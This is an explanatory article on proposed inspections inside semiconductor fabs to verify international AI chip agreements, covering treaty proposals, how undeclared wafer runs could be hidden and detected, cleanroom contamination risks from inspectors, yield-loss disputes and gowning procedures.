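# On-site inspection inside semiconductor cleanrooms

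## Why would inspectors go inside a chip fab, and what kind of place is it?

On-site inspection of semiconductor fabs is a proposed way of checking whether countries keep to an international agreement on AI chips. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Inspectors from another country or an international body would visit the fabs that a government has declared and try to confirm that they make no AI chips beyond those the government has reported. Nobody appears to have carried out such an inspection yet. The idea comes from a small literature on AI treaties, most of it written since 2023. That literature draws heavily on nuclear and chemical arms control and contains little about the visit itself.

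### Why an agreement on chips needs the fab

Treaty writers favor controlling chips because chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, whereas anyone who has an algorithm can copy it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty on this basis. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training above a fixed amount of computation. Any group of more than 16 NVIDIA H100 processors, or their equivalent, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. This limit is low, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

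Data-centre inspections depend on a complete list of chips. An inspector can check that the listed chips are present, but has no record to check for a chip that was never listed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips from manufacture onwards. They think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate new cutting-edge AI chips.

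Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that if every new chip comes under control as it leaves production, the coalition has to search for hidden computing capacity only once, when the agreement starts. If new chips leak, it has to keep searching indefinitely. They also expect this search to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, because satellites can reliably spot a data centre above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss anything smaller. The leaked chips might not even have to be in one place. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency.

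*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes several ways a government could evade chip accounting. It could build a secret fab, hide extra machines inside a declared one, or take chips from a data centre, warehouse or lorry after they had entered the accounts. It could also declare its fabs and machines truthfully but under-report what they make.

The case for sending inspectors inside chip fabs is that a government could more easily under-report the output of a declared fab than hide a secret one. A secret fab for advanced chips is a large building that needs very rare equipment. According to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank report, the Dutch company ASML ships all of the machines that print chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and 90% of the next most advanced kind. A declared fab already has machines, staff, chemicals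 and electricity for a legitimate reason, and any unreported chips come out of the same process as the declared ones.

### Three violations in a declared fab

In an undeclared run, a declared fab processes wafers that it does not report to the inspectors. Fabs move and process wafers in groups called lots. A fab could carry out an undeclared run in three ways, which leave different traces.

A fab could process a whole lot from start to finish without reporting it (an unreported lot). It could also report a product correctly except for the number of wafers, such as by making 1,050 wafers of a declared AI chip and reporting 1,000 (extra wafers). Or it could report the right number under the wrong name, such as by making a forbidden AI design and reporting it as a permitted phone processor (a disguised design). Wafers of a disguised design do appear in the report, but under a false name, so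 for practical purposes they count as undeclared runs.

Different checks catch different violations. A complete and honest count of wafers would expose unreported lots and extra wafers, but it would miss a disguised design because the total would be correct. Comparing the circuit on a wafer with the declared design would expose the disguise but not extra wafers, since each is a faithful copy of a legitimate one. An unreported lot may carry a permitted or a forbidden design, so examining its circuits may not reveal the violation. An inspector has to find out that the lot exists and is missing from the accounts.

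### Inside the building

A modern fab for advanced chips works on wafers 300 mm across, a little wider than a dinner plate. Its main space is the cleanroom, a hall that can cover several football pitches, where filtered and controlled air keeps particles and vapours away from the wafers. The air usually blows down from filters in the ceiling and leaves through a perforated floor. The standard ISO 14644-1 grades air cleanliness by ISO class, and a lower number means fewer particles. People constantly shed particles, so the fab limits how many are inside, and everyone who enters puts on special garments in a set order, a procedure called gowning.

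The subfab, the level below the cleanroom, holds the vacuum pumps, waste-gas treatment equipment and chemical supply for the machines above. Pipes and cables connect the two levels through the floor. Someone standing in the cleanroom often sees only part of an installation.

Fab workers call these machines tools. A large fab has hundreds or more, in long rows, each enclosed in its own housing. Some lay down thin films, some etch material away, and others implant atoms, polish or clean the surface, or measure the result. Lithography scanners print the pattern. In an EUV scanner, a laser makes the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second, as AEI describes. The light then carries the image of a photomask onto the wafer.

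A photomask is a patterned plate that holds one layer of one chip design. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, and a full set costs millions of dollars. Fabs keep masks in dedicated protective boxes and storage systems and bring them to the scanners when they are needed for a lot. Masks also distinguish the three violations. A disguised design requires a set of masks for the forbidden chip, either kept in the building or brought in and out, while extra wafers of a declared product require no new masks.

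The wafers are almost never in the open. They travel in a carrier, a sealed plastic box called a FOUP (front-opening unified pod) that holds up to 25 wafers. One lot usually fills one carrier. Vehicles on a ceiling track, the overhead transport, carry the boxes across the hall and lower them onto the front of a tool. The tool opens the box's door against its own housing, and a robot arm takes the wafers in one at a time and later returns them the same way. Between steps, the carriers wait in tall automated cupboards or on racks that hang beside the track. A visitor on the floor therefore sees closed machines and boxes moving overhead, but little of what the fab is making.

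A fab's manufacturing execution system is the software that tracks every lot, determines its next step, sends its carrier to a tool and controls what the tool does to the wafers. Carriers have machine-readable tags and wafers have identifying marks, but a tag holds only a number, which the system's database links to a description such as "phone processor, customer A, step 412". The system also tracks wafers that will never become products: test wafers, which technicians use to check that a tool is working properly; engineering lots for trying out changes to the process; and lots that went wrong and await scrapping. A fab has legitimate reasons for all of these, but someone could also put any of these labels on a lot that should not be there.

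A lot typically starts as blank wafers loaded into a carrier, and the system gives it an identity and a route. One tool deposits a film, another coats it with light-sensitive resist, a scanner prints the pattern, and an etcher cuts the pattern into the film. The wafers are then cleaned and measured, and the process repeats for the next layer, often on the same kinds of tools. The route for an advanced chip can exceed a thousand steps, and the time from first step to last, called the cycle time, runs to months at the leading edge. Because lots keep returning to the same tools, two carriers waiting side by side may hold different products for different customers, one nearly finished and the other just begun.

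A fab doesn't produce finished AI chips. It ships whole wafers, and other facilities usually cut them up, package the processors with stacks of memory and test the result. Scher and colleagues make a hopeful claim in the treaty literature that AI chips are easy to tell from other chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. These signs are harder to use inside a fab. The memory comes from other production lines and joins the processor only at packaging. The matrix circuits are already on the wafer, but an inspector would need to examine the wafer, or trust a document about it, to know that.

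### An example fab

A hypothetical fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month, each of which spends three months in production, has 40,000 × 3 = 120,000 wafers inside at any time. At 25 wafers to a carrier, they fill about 4,800 carriers. Suppose that 1% of production is undeclared.

| | Whole fab | Undeclared run of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started each month | 40,000 | 400 |
| Wafers inside at any time | 120,000 | 1,200 |
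| Carriers inside at any time | about 4,800 | about 48 |

The arithmetic assumes full carriers, steady production and cheating that continues month after month. Real fabs have some part-filled carriers, such as those holding engineering lots, and so use more carriers for the same number of wafers. If the cheating is continuous, 16 carriers of undeclared wafers enter and 16 leave each month, so about 48 are always in the building. A single batch of 48 carriers, started at once, would leave the building after three months.

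One per cent of the fab's output is a lot for an AI agreement, though it might be negligible for the fab's revenue. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100. Assuming, for this example, that half of them work, 400 wafers a month yield 12,000 processors. In estimating the cost of inspections, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 AI chips running for a year. The example fab would make 10,000 within a month of its first undeclared wafers coming out, and 100,000 in less than nine months. A single carrier of wafers would yield about 750 processors, while the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100s. The cheat would still need memory and packaging for all the processors, and other checks could catch the run at those stages.

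### What inspectors would do, according to the proposals

The published proposals give inspectors three different jobs: judging what a fab could make, counting what it makes, and checking that its chips have the features an agreement requires.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, focus mainly on capacity. If inspectors find EUV machines, they know roughly what kind of chip the site can produce. They could also work out an upper bound on output from the floor area or the number of lithography tools. This information is easy to collect and hard to fake, and it would help against a government that hides machines in a declared fab. It would be much less useful for detecting an undeclared production run. The example fab can make 40,000 wafers a month whether or not it reports 400 of them, and no estimate from floor area is accurate to 1%.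 Scanner counts would not be much better, because the number of wafers a scanner can process depends on how many layers each product needs and how often the machine is down.

Wasil and colleagues also mention continuous monitoring, with inspectors present all the time. They briefly describe evasion at chip factories as concealing unauthorised manufacturing capabilities, which is a different problem from a fab misreporting how it uses its authorised ones. For precedent they look to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors tour a plant, draw up a plan, inspect and then go through the records. A proposal published by Uppsala University (2026) also follows the OPCW model. Inspectors would visit the most important AI facilities both routinely and after an automatic alarm, so no state would have to accuse another before an inspection could take place.

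Baker makes the most specific suggestions for counting chips, and they give human inspectors a surprisingly small role. To detect under-reported production, Baker suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply, tracking the fab's purchases of materials, and permanently monitoring the gates for undeclared shipments. Inspectors would walk through the fab to detect the other violation, hidden machines. They would look for undeclared equipment and compare the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms. Baker's full list for leading fabs also includes declared accounts of chips and machines, and inspections for tampering and diversion. The list is labeled "not a policy suggestion" because it was meant to show that methods with a record in nuclear arms control could in principle work for chip fabs.

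Baker's cost estimate also assumes that inspectors can verify production levels without interrupting production, for instance by monitoring what goes into and comes out of the machines. Baker writes that costs could be much higher if they cannot.

The third job is to check for safeguards that some agreements would require in every AI chip, such as a unique identifier or a mechanism that reports how the chip is being used. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors examine a sample of chips for the safeguard, perhaps midway through production. Baker considers inspecting the chip-making machines to verify that they build the safeguard in from the start, but warns that this might be much harder technically, disrupt the fab more and put its secrets at greater risk. Baker's warning is about required features, but much the same objections would apply to reading a machine's settings to search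 for undeclared runs.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the related question of whether a chip has been tampered with between design and manufacture. It finds that no single technique protects well enough and suggests neutral third-party verifiers as one way around the industry's secrecy. A chip from an undeclared production run could pass every test for tampering, because it need not have been tampered with.

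Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have the coalition's technical body monitor AI chip production from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, so that it can track each new chip until someone installs it in a declared building. The draft leaves the monitoring methods, and the definition of a chip production facility, to an annex that does not yet exist. Article VI does not mention inspectors inside fabs, whereas Article VII, on data centres, specifies in-person inspectors and tamper-proof cameras.

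The main precedent they cite for factories also kept inspectors outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at the gates of former missile plants could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving the site, but could not go in. The draft comes closest to discussing a fab visit in a comment about Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors. Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues hope for a similar arrangement for AI, including openness to routine and challenge inspections.

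The one strict provision in Article VI halts production of AI chips where tracking and monitoring are not feasible or not in place, until the technical body is satisfied. A fab owner who thinks inspectors in the cleanroom intolerable would then have to weigh them against a halt in AI chip production rather than against business as usual.

### How feasible the authors think it is

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found fab inspections in three: those of Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. Six of the eight, including the draft treaty, call for some form of chip production tracking. The more common position is therefore that someone must know what the fabs produce, without specifying how. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that production tracking would work today, with a halt to production as the fallback, but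 they assess only technical feasibility and not commercial, legal or sovereignty problems.

Scher and Thiergart give the most optimistic rating of the inspections themselves, with "High" feasibility and under a year needed. Their table entry, a few lines long, describes physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs using human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. The aim is to check that a fab has the capacity it claims, builds in the agreed safeguards and does no unauthorised production.

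They use "High" to mean that they know of no major technological hurdle. The rating assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the effort of thousands of people, where a mechanism needs it, is easy to arrange. They call these assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of their estimates, which they made quickly. The entry does not discuss air quality, escorts, trade secrets or how an inspector would recognise an undeclared lot, so it is best read as a claim that inspecting a fab requires no new invention.

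Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reaches a similar rating in a review of 20 mechanisms. The review groups physical inspection of data centres, fabs and chip storage sites into one entry and gives it the top grade, "currently deployable", which Ansari reserves for mechanisms that exist as working prototypes or are in regular use. Ansari's stated limitation is that inspections require many people and don't provide continuous monitoring.

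The same entry quotes a much more cautious view. Miles Brundage and colleagues have proposed four levels of assurance for auditing AI, the highest of which includes short-notice inspections of physical facilities, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Ansari quotes their judgement that the highest levels are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They were writing about audits of AI, not chip factories, so their judgement does not transfer directly. It also concerns a different task from the readiness rating that Ansari cites in the entry, which was for periodic inspections of data centres. Many inspectorates already send people to look round sites, but an agreement on AI chips would require inspectors to catch a government that had prepared the site to deceive them. On fabs, Ansari relies on Wasil and colleagues,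 who expect inspections to need some further research but no fundamentally new technology.

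## Would inspectors contaminate the wafers?

The most obvious objection to inspectors is that people carry contaminants, and fabs spend heavily on keeping skin, breath and clothing away from wafers. The evidence suggests that a properly dressed inspector who walks past closed tools adds little to the risk that a fab already accepts from its own staff. The risk rises sharply if someone opens a carrier or a tool. Disputes over money may be a harder problem. If yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, falls in the weeks after a visit, the fab may blame the inspectors, and neither side could easily prove the cause.

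### How a person can ruin a chip

People shed their outermost layer of skin every day, and their clothing sheds fibres. Whyte and Hejab (2007), in *Particle and microbial airborne dispersion from people*, estimate the daily skin loss at about a billion cells, which come off as flakes and fragments typically 20 micrometres (µm) across. A flake that size is about a thousand times as wide as the finest lines on an advanced chip.

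A particle that lands on the light-sensitive resist casts a shadow, so the scanner fails to print the pattern beneath it. A particle that lands just before etching shields the film under it, which can leave two wires connected that should be separate. If the next film buries the particle, the bump may push later layers out of focus. Cleaning removes many particles, but one in the wrong place on any of the dozens of layers is enough to ruin a chip, though it usually leaves the other chips on the wafer unharmed.

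Vapours can do wider damage. The usual cleanroom filters catch particles but let gases through. In the resists that fabs use for fine patterns, light releases a trace of acid. When a tool then heats the wafer, each acid molecule sets off many reactions that make the resist soluble. Ammonia, which is in breath and sweat, neutralises the acid. A few parts per billion of ammonia in the air can leave an insoluble skin on top of the resist, so that lines come out misshapen or merge. This can happen to every chip on every wafer that passes through the tool, so fabs fit chemical filters to scanners and to the machines that coat and develop resist.

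Cosmetics give off organic vapours and may contain metals. Sweat contains sodium, which can drift through a transistor's insulation and change the voltage at which the transistor switches. Smokers keep exhaling smoke particles for some minutes after a cigarette. When Intel let a reporter and a videographer into a fab in Oregon in March 2026, it told them before their flight not to wear their usual deodorant, lotion, hairspray or makeup, according to Business Insider's *Inside Intel's AI Chip Factory Where Humans Are the Greatest Threat*. The reporter also had to leave a paper notebook outside, because ordinary paper sheds particles.

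Someone walking across a floor can build up several thousand volts of static charge without noticing. A discharge can burn through insulating layers a few nanometres thick, and a charged wafer attracts particles. Fabs remove the charge with conductive footwear and floors, and with devices that release ions into the air.

Vibration matters because a scanner has to align each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres. Intel built its fab on a foundation that absorbs even the vibrations from air-conditioning units in neighbouring buildings. But Intel's staff walk the floor all day, so a few inspectors should make little difference. An inspector could do more harm by accidentally knocking into a tool or leaning on its emergency-off button, which might ruin the wafers inside.

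### How clean the air has to be

The ISO 14644-1 standard sets the maximum number of particles in a cubic metre of air with one formula:

C = 10^N × (0.1/D)^2.08

Here N is the ISO class, D is a particle size in micrometres, and C is the maximum number of particles of that size or larger per cubic metre. For class 5, the limit at 0.5 µm is 10^5 × (0.1/0.5)^2.08, or about 3,520, and the limit at 0.3 µm is 10^5 × (0.1/0.3)^2.08, or about 10,200. Each step down in class divides the limit by ten, so the class 3 limits are 35 at 0.5 µm and 102 at 0.3 µm. Ordinary room air is around class 9, with about 35 million particles of 0.5 µm or larger per cubic metre.

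Intel's staff told Business Insider that a cubic metre of air in their fab can hold no more than eight particles bigger than 1 µm. The formula gives a limit of 8.3 for class 3, so the fab is very clean even for an industry where many fabs run at class 5 or worse. The class depends only on particles. A room could meet class 3 and still hold enough ammonia to spoil photoresist. Airborne chemicals are covered in a separate part of the standard, ISO 14644-8.

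### How much people shed

Many cleanroom guides rely on a table by the American cleanroom engineer Philip Austin that gives the number of particles people emit in different garments. *Choosing and Organizing Cleanroom Furniture to Meet Recommended Gowning Protocol*, a guide from an equipment vendor, reproduces it as the Austin Contamination Index. The figures range from 10 million particles a minute for someone walking fast in a smock to 1,000 for someone walking at the same speed in a membrane-fabric coverall.

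Whyte and Hejab's peer-reviewed measurements are less encouraging. The researchers had 55 people, most of whom worked in a pharmaceutical cleanroom, march one at a time in a small chamber with filtered air. They marched to a metronome while swinging their arms up to shoulder height. Each person did this once in indoor clothes and once with a polyester coverall, hood, mask, gloves and knee-length boots on top.

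Moschner's *Human source of contamination* reports similar tests by Dastex, a German supplier of cleanroom garments. Ten people wearing coveralls, full hoods and overboots stood still and walked on the spot. The test deliberately left out fast or extreme movements.

| Source | Clothing | Activity | Particles counted | Number a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin index | Smock | Fast walk | ≥0.3 µm | 10,000,000 |
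| Austin index | Standard coverall | Fast walk | ≥0.3 µm | 1,000,000 |
| Austin index | Tyvek coverall | Fast walk | ≥0.3 µm | 100,000 |
| Austin index | Membrane coverall | Fast walk | ≥0.3 µm | 1,000 |
| Whyte and Hejab | Indoor clothes | Marching | ≥0.5 µm | 2,130,000 |
| Whyte and Hejab | Coverall, hood, boots | Marching | ≥0.5 µm | 1,020,000 |
| Moschner | Street clothes | Walking on the spot | ≥0.5 µm | 1,770,000 |
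| Moschner | Coverall, hood, overboots | Walking on the spot | ≥0.5 µm | 106,000 |
| Moschner | Coverall, hood, overboots | Standing | ≥0.5 µm | 28,800 |

The two sets of measurements are roughly similar for people in everyday clothes but differ almost tenfold for people in coveralls. Part of the gap may come from the exercise, since marching with swinging arms is harder than walking on the spot. The garments may also matter. Whyte and Hejab's had been used far more than 50 times on average, and *Particle and bacterial colony emissions from garments and humans in pharmaceutical cleanrooms*, a Taiwanese study, found that emissions rise as garments go through more laundry cycles. Dastex also has a commercial interest in showing that garments work. The different size limits explain less, because counting from 0.3 µm instead of 0.5 µm would perhaps double or triple a total.

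The Austin index is probably the least reliable of the three. For all five garments, it lists exactly 100 times as many particles for a fast walk as for standing still, which looks more like a rule of thumb than measurements. In Moschner's tests, walking raised emissions about 20-fold in street clothes and less than fourfold in a full coverall. The index also lists lower emissions for a two-piece coverall than for the standard one, but in the Taiwanese study two-piece garments released 2 to 3.5 times as many 0.5 µm particles as one-piece garments. Moschner calls the few published figures very vague and dates Austin's to around 1970.

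Which inspectors enter a cleanroom may matter more than what they wear. Whyte and Hejab found that cleanroom garments only halved the average number of 0.5 µm particles but cut 5 µm particles ninefold, because woven fabric stops large particles better than small ones. *Validation and application of the personnel factor for the garment* (Hu and Shiue, 2016) also found that more particles get through the fabric as their size falls below 1 µm. Among people wearing the same cleanroom clothing in Whyte and Hejab's study, the heaviest shedder emitted 11.7 million particles a minute, almost 150 times as many as the lightest, who emitted 79,700. A fab could reasonably ask inspectors to spend a few minutes in a test chamber before their first visit to measure how many particles they shed.

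It could also supply their underclothes. In Moschner's tests, people walking in cotton jogging suits gave off about 35 million particles a minute, some 20 times as many as people in their own street clothes. Moschner cites another study in which wearing synthetic rather than cotton underclothes beneath cleanroom garments cut emissions by half or more.

### One more person in moving air

Suppose an inspector gives off 100,000 particles of 0.3 µm or larger a minute, the Austin figure for a fast walk in a Tyvek coverall. Suppose also that the fab blows 1,000 cubic metres of filtered air a minute through the area. If the particles mix evenly into that air, the inspector adds 100,000 / 1,000 = 100 particles per cubic metre. This is about 1% of the class 5 limit of 10,200. In a class 3 hall, where the limit is 102, one inspector would use up nearly all of it.

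A person marching and shedding particles at the average rate Whyte and Hejab measured would add 1,020 particles of 0.5 µm or larger to each cubic metre of air, which is 29% of the class 5 limit for that size. The person who shed the most in their tests would add more than three times the limit.

These figures assume that the air is well mixed, but in a modern fab it is not. The air flows down at perhaps 0.3 metres a second, so 1,000 cubic metres a minute would come through only about 56 square metres of ceiling. Intel's guide said that the Oregon fab has 12 football fields of cleanroom, or about 64,000 square metres, which would get over a thousand times as much air. If the inspector's particles spread through all that air, they would add less than one per cubic metre.

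In practice, the air carries most of the particles down through the floor close to the inspector, so a wafer several metres away receives almost none. The concentration is much higher directly below the inspector's arms. If all 100,000 particles go down in a column of air one metre square, the concentration there is about 5,600 per cubic metre, 56 times the mixed estimate.

Real airflow is also messier than a column because body heat makes air rise around a person, a walker drags air along behind, and tools and benches create eddies. *The research on the particle concentration distribution of directed airflow in cleanrooms* treats the height and size of the air outlets, as well as the number of people, as variables to test. To find out where an inspector's particles go, a fab would have to take measurements along the inspector's actual route.

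Fewer particles land on a wafer than these concentrations may suggest. According to Whyte and Hejab, a particle d micrometres across settles through still air at 0.0032 × d² centimetres a second. A 0.5 µm particle therefore sinks about 3 centimetres an hour, and a 5 µm particle nearly 3 metres. If 1% of the inspector's particles are 5 µm across, close to Moschner's result for people in full coveralls, and the rest are 0.5 µm, an uncovered 300 mm wafer would collect about 0.4 particles an hour in the mixed air and more than 20 below the inspector's arms. The estimate leaves out static attraction and turbulence, which could raise both numbers, but it shows that an inspector does much less harm by being in the hall than by leaning over an open wafer.

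If 100 employees are already working on the cleanroom floor, a team of five inspectors raises the number of people there by 5%. The fab could offset this increase by sending five employees on a break while the inspectors are inside.

### What sealed carriers changed

In older fabs, staff carried wafers in open cassettes, so the whole room had to be clean enough for bare silicon. The carriers and enclosed tools described earlier confine the cleanest air to small spaces that people do not enter. A tool's front end has its own fans and filters and holds its air at slightly higher pressure than the hall, so air leaks outwards. An inspector's skin flakes would have to get through a carrier's seal or move against this outward flow to reach a wafer.

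Carriers protect wafers less well against gases. Vapours can slowly enter through the plastic and seals, which is one reason fabs flush carriers with nitrogen. But freshly etched wafers also give off corrosive residues inside the carriers, and these probably cause more trouble than vapours from products a visitor uses, such as shampoo.

Wafers lose their protection when someone opens a carrier by hand. Opening a tool for maintenance can be worse, because dirt left inside may reach every wafer the tool handles until technicians clean and retest it. An agreement could therefore let inspectors walk the floor and leave any opening of carriers or tools to the fab's own equipment. If inspectors needed to see a wafer, the fab could send its carrier to a measuring tool, which would open it in clean air as usual.

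### What has ruined wafers in practice

The best-documented contamination losses began with bad materials. In January 2019, TSMC discovered that a supplier had delivered a faulty batch of photoresist to its Fab 14B in Taiwan. According to TSMC (2019), a component of the resist had been treated abnormally and formed a foreign polymer. The company noticed only when wafer yields deviated from normal. TSMC recorded a loss of NT$3.4 billion, or roughly US$110 million, in its annual report. The cost is often given as US$550 million, but that was about how much TSMC expected its first-quarter revenue to fall, and it expected to make up the scrapped wafers and the revenue in the next quarter.

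In February 2022 Western Digital (2022) announced that contamination of "certain material" was affecting production at two Japanese plants it ran with Kioxia. In March it estimated that it had lost about 7 exabytes (7 billion gigabytes) of flash memory and said both plants had returned to normal operations in late February. Western Digital later recorded $207 million in charges for scrapped wafers, rework, decontamination and the fixed costs of idle capacity. That figure excludes Kioxia's losses.

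Samsung lost batches of memory wafers in 2019 after exposing them to contaminated equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Memory Production Impacted by Equipment Issue*. The company estimated the damage in the millions of dollars, but TechSpot quoted an anonymous source who thought it could be much higher. Suppliers can also cause smaller incidents, as in 2021, when some TSMC production lines in Tainan received substandard gas. TSMC switched to other sources and expected no delivery delays (Taipei Times, 2021).

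None of these companies blamed a visitor. This is only weak evidence that visitors are safe, because Western Digital did not say how its material became contaminated, and companies announce only losses large enough to interest investors. If a visitor spoiled 20 chips, the loss would go unnoticed in the fab's ordinary yield figures. The incidents suggest that a large loss requires contaminating something that touches thousands of wafers, such as a chemical, a gas or the inside of a tool, and an inspector in the aisle touches none of these.

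Failures unrelated to dirt can cost as much as contamination. A computer virus that spread through TSMC's systems and tools in August 2018 cost the company NT$2.6 billion, about three-quarters of the photoresist loss. An inspector's infected laptop could therefore do far more damage than particles from the inspector's clothing. In September 2025, a power fault at a gas supplier stopped TSMC's Arizona fab for at least a few hours and led it to scrap thousands of wafers, according to unnamed sources in Culpium's *TSMC Arizona Outage Saw Fab Halt, Apple Wafers Scrapped*. TSMC confirmed the outage to Tom's Hardware, but not the losses (*TSMC confirms September power outage at Fab 21 in Arizona*).

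An incident at SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in early 2025 partly supports the fab's side, because it shows that work on open equipment can go wrong. The incident happened during annual maintenance, disrupting production lines and lowering yield, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes*. SMIC forecast that its sales would fall by 4% to 6% in the next quarter, when outside projections had been for a rise of about 8%, according to The Edge Singapore. But the problem arose because US restrictions kept foreign engineers out and SMIC's own staff had to do maintenance that the tool suppliers' engineers usually do, according to Electronics Weekly's *SMIC Q2 revenues to take 6% hit due to tool maintenance* (2025). The cause therefore seems to have been a lack of skill with the machines rather than the presence of outsiders.

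The objection that inspection endangers output is therefore strong if inspectors open carriers, reach into tools, connect devices or stop production, and weak if they only walk through the hall. The example fab starts about 56 wafers an hour, so stopping production for an hour could lose the output of more than two full carriers, about the same loss as dropping two carriers.

### Who pays if yield falls

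Even if inspectors do no harm, a fab may lose yield after they leave. Chris Auth, an Intel vice president, told Business Insider that a mistake costs $50,000 to $500,000 per wafer. At that rate, dropping a carrier of 25 wafers would cost $1.25 million to $12.5 million. A claim for that loss would be easy to settle because people would have seen the carrier fall.

A small drop in yield would cost more and be much harder to trace. If the example fab lost an extra 1% of its output for one month, it would lose the equivalent of 400 wafers, worth between $20 million and $200 million at Auth's figures. Yield can move by that much for many reasons, including a new batch of chemicals, a worn part or a change to the process. Cycle times are so long that a wafer that picked up a defect during the visit might not fail a test until months later. TSMC knew which batch of resist was at fault and had all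 its own records, but still took from 19 January to 15 February 2019 to finish assessing the affected wafers.

Companies sometimes recover such losses from others. After a power outage in June 2019 damaged tools and wafers at its Yokkaichi plants, Western Digital received $75 million from "other parties" in its 2021 financial year and $7 million in the next. It did not name them, so the payments may have come from insurers, suppliers or both. The cause was an outage with a known date and time. The date of a visit is also known, but that alone doesn't show that the visitors caused a defect.

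An agreement could reduce disputes over contamination by specifying in advance what evidence to collect. Particle counters could run along the inspectors' route for several days before the visit and throughout it, and the fab could log every wafer carrier and tool opened nearby. The fab could then claim compensation only for wafers exposed at the logged places and times. An outside expert could judge the claims, and a fund from the member governments could pay them. Without such a rule, a fab could cite contamination whenever it wanted to keep inspectors out, and a government could present the refusal as a technical matter.

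Claims for damaged wafers would also give inspectors information. To prove its loss, a fab would have to identify the damaged lots and show what share of their chips normally work. An honest fab might accept a small loss rather than file a claim, because yield is among the figures that chipmakers guard most closely. A cheating fab would have to leave undeclared lots out of its claim or explain why they were there.

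## What must inspectors do to enter, and which areas would stay restricted?

A fab could get a trained inspector from the gate to the cleanroom floor in under half an hour, not counting walking time, and its own staff follow most of the same rules every day. Equipment is harder to bring in than people. A fab would probably keep some rooms closed, often to protect secrets, but it could just as easily cite dust or poisonous gas.

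Chipmakers seldom publish their entry rules. NY CREATES's *Cleanroom Protocol Requirements* (2024) is one detailed public set that covers guests. NY CREATES runs the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State, where companies develop chip processes in shared cleanrooms. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Aerospace Cleanrooms and Associated Controlled Environments* (2019) applies to building spacecraft, not chips, but it sets minimum requirements for each ISO class. Several universities publish rules for their small teaching and research cleanrooms, but these are a weaker guide to a commercial fab.

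### From the gate to the floor

At Albany, visitors need approval before they enter, and each person opens the door with their own badge instead of following a colleague through. An inspected fab would need the same information about inspectors as about any other visitor. If governments exchanged lists of inspectors' names in advance, the fab could prepare badges and would have less excuse to dispute their identities at the gate.

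Next, the inspectors hand over their devices. Intel's rules have varied by site. On the Oregon visit, it told Business Insider to keep phones in airplane mode and Bluetooth off, but it let the videographer bring a camera. When MobileSyrup (2025) toured Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona five months earlier, the company took phones and smartwatches because they might interfere with equipment. It also refused cameras, mostly because it makes chips for other companies there. The Oregon visit followed months of planning, so a camera ban seems negotiable.

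NY CREATES requires everyone who enters, including guests, to have safety training and a certificate in cleanroom rules. ASTM also calls for visitors to be trained, though not in maintenance or testing, and for everyone to be recertified every two years. Inspectors could complete the general training before they travel, perhaps at a training cleanroom. The fab would still have to show them its own alarms and escape routes.

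Inspectors must prepare for some cleanroom rules before they arrive. ASTM bans cosmetics, hair spray, smoking and tobacco from cleanrooms. NY CREATES also bans perfume, sweets, tissues and ordinary paper, so inspectors would need a notebook that doesn't shed fibres, like the one Intel gave Business Insider's reporter. ASTM would keep out anyone who is coughing or sneezing until they recover. Normal practice would therefore allow a fab to turn away an inspector with a cold, so an inspection team should bring a spare member.

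The gowning procedure for Albany's main cleanrooms lists 12 steps. An inspector would hold each shoe in a brush vacuum for five seconds, walk over a sticky mat, clean both hands, put on gloves and clean those too. The inspector would then put on a hairnet, and a beard cover if they have facial hair, before sitting on a bench between the dirty and clean sides of the room and swinging each foot across as soon as its shoe is covered. Next, they would put on a mask, if site policy requires one, then the hood and the jumpsuit, which must not touch the floor. Finally, they would check the outfit for tears and loose hair, put on safety glasses and walk in slowly.

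The gowning order varies. ASTM says to dress from the top down and put on shoes after the coverall. The University of Waterloo QNFCF's *Gowning Procedure & Guidelines* and Teimouri and Malhotra's *AggieFab Gowning Procedure* (2017), which covers a cleanroom at Texas A&M, both start with shoe covers and add boots over them near the end. An inspector who has learned one fab's sequence will still need supervision when first gowning at another.

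ASTM requires people to enter cleanrooms of ISO class 6 or cleaner through an airlock or an air shower, a small chamber where jets of filtered air blow loose particles off garments. Albany's 12 steps don't include an air shower. MobileSyrup's reporter said the series of doors at Fab 52 felt like a spaceship's airlock.

On the way out, inspectors take everything off in roughly the reverse order and throw away their gloves, hairnets and shoe covers. At two of Albany's cleanrooms, people are not allowed to leave the gowning area by the door they came in. NY CREATES lets people hang up a jumpsuit and wear it again for up to a week, but ASTM calls for a fresh one at every entry to an ISO class 4 or 5 room. Under either rule, an inspector who goes out to make a phone call has to gown again.

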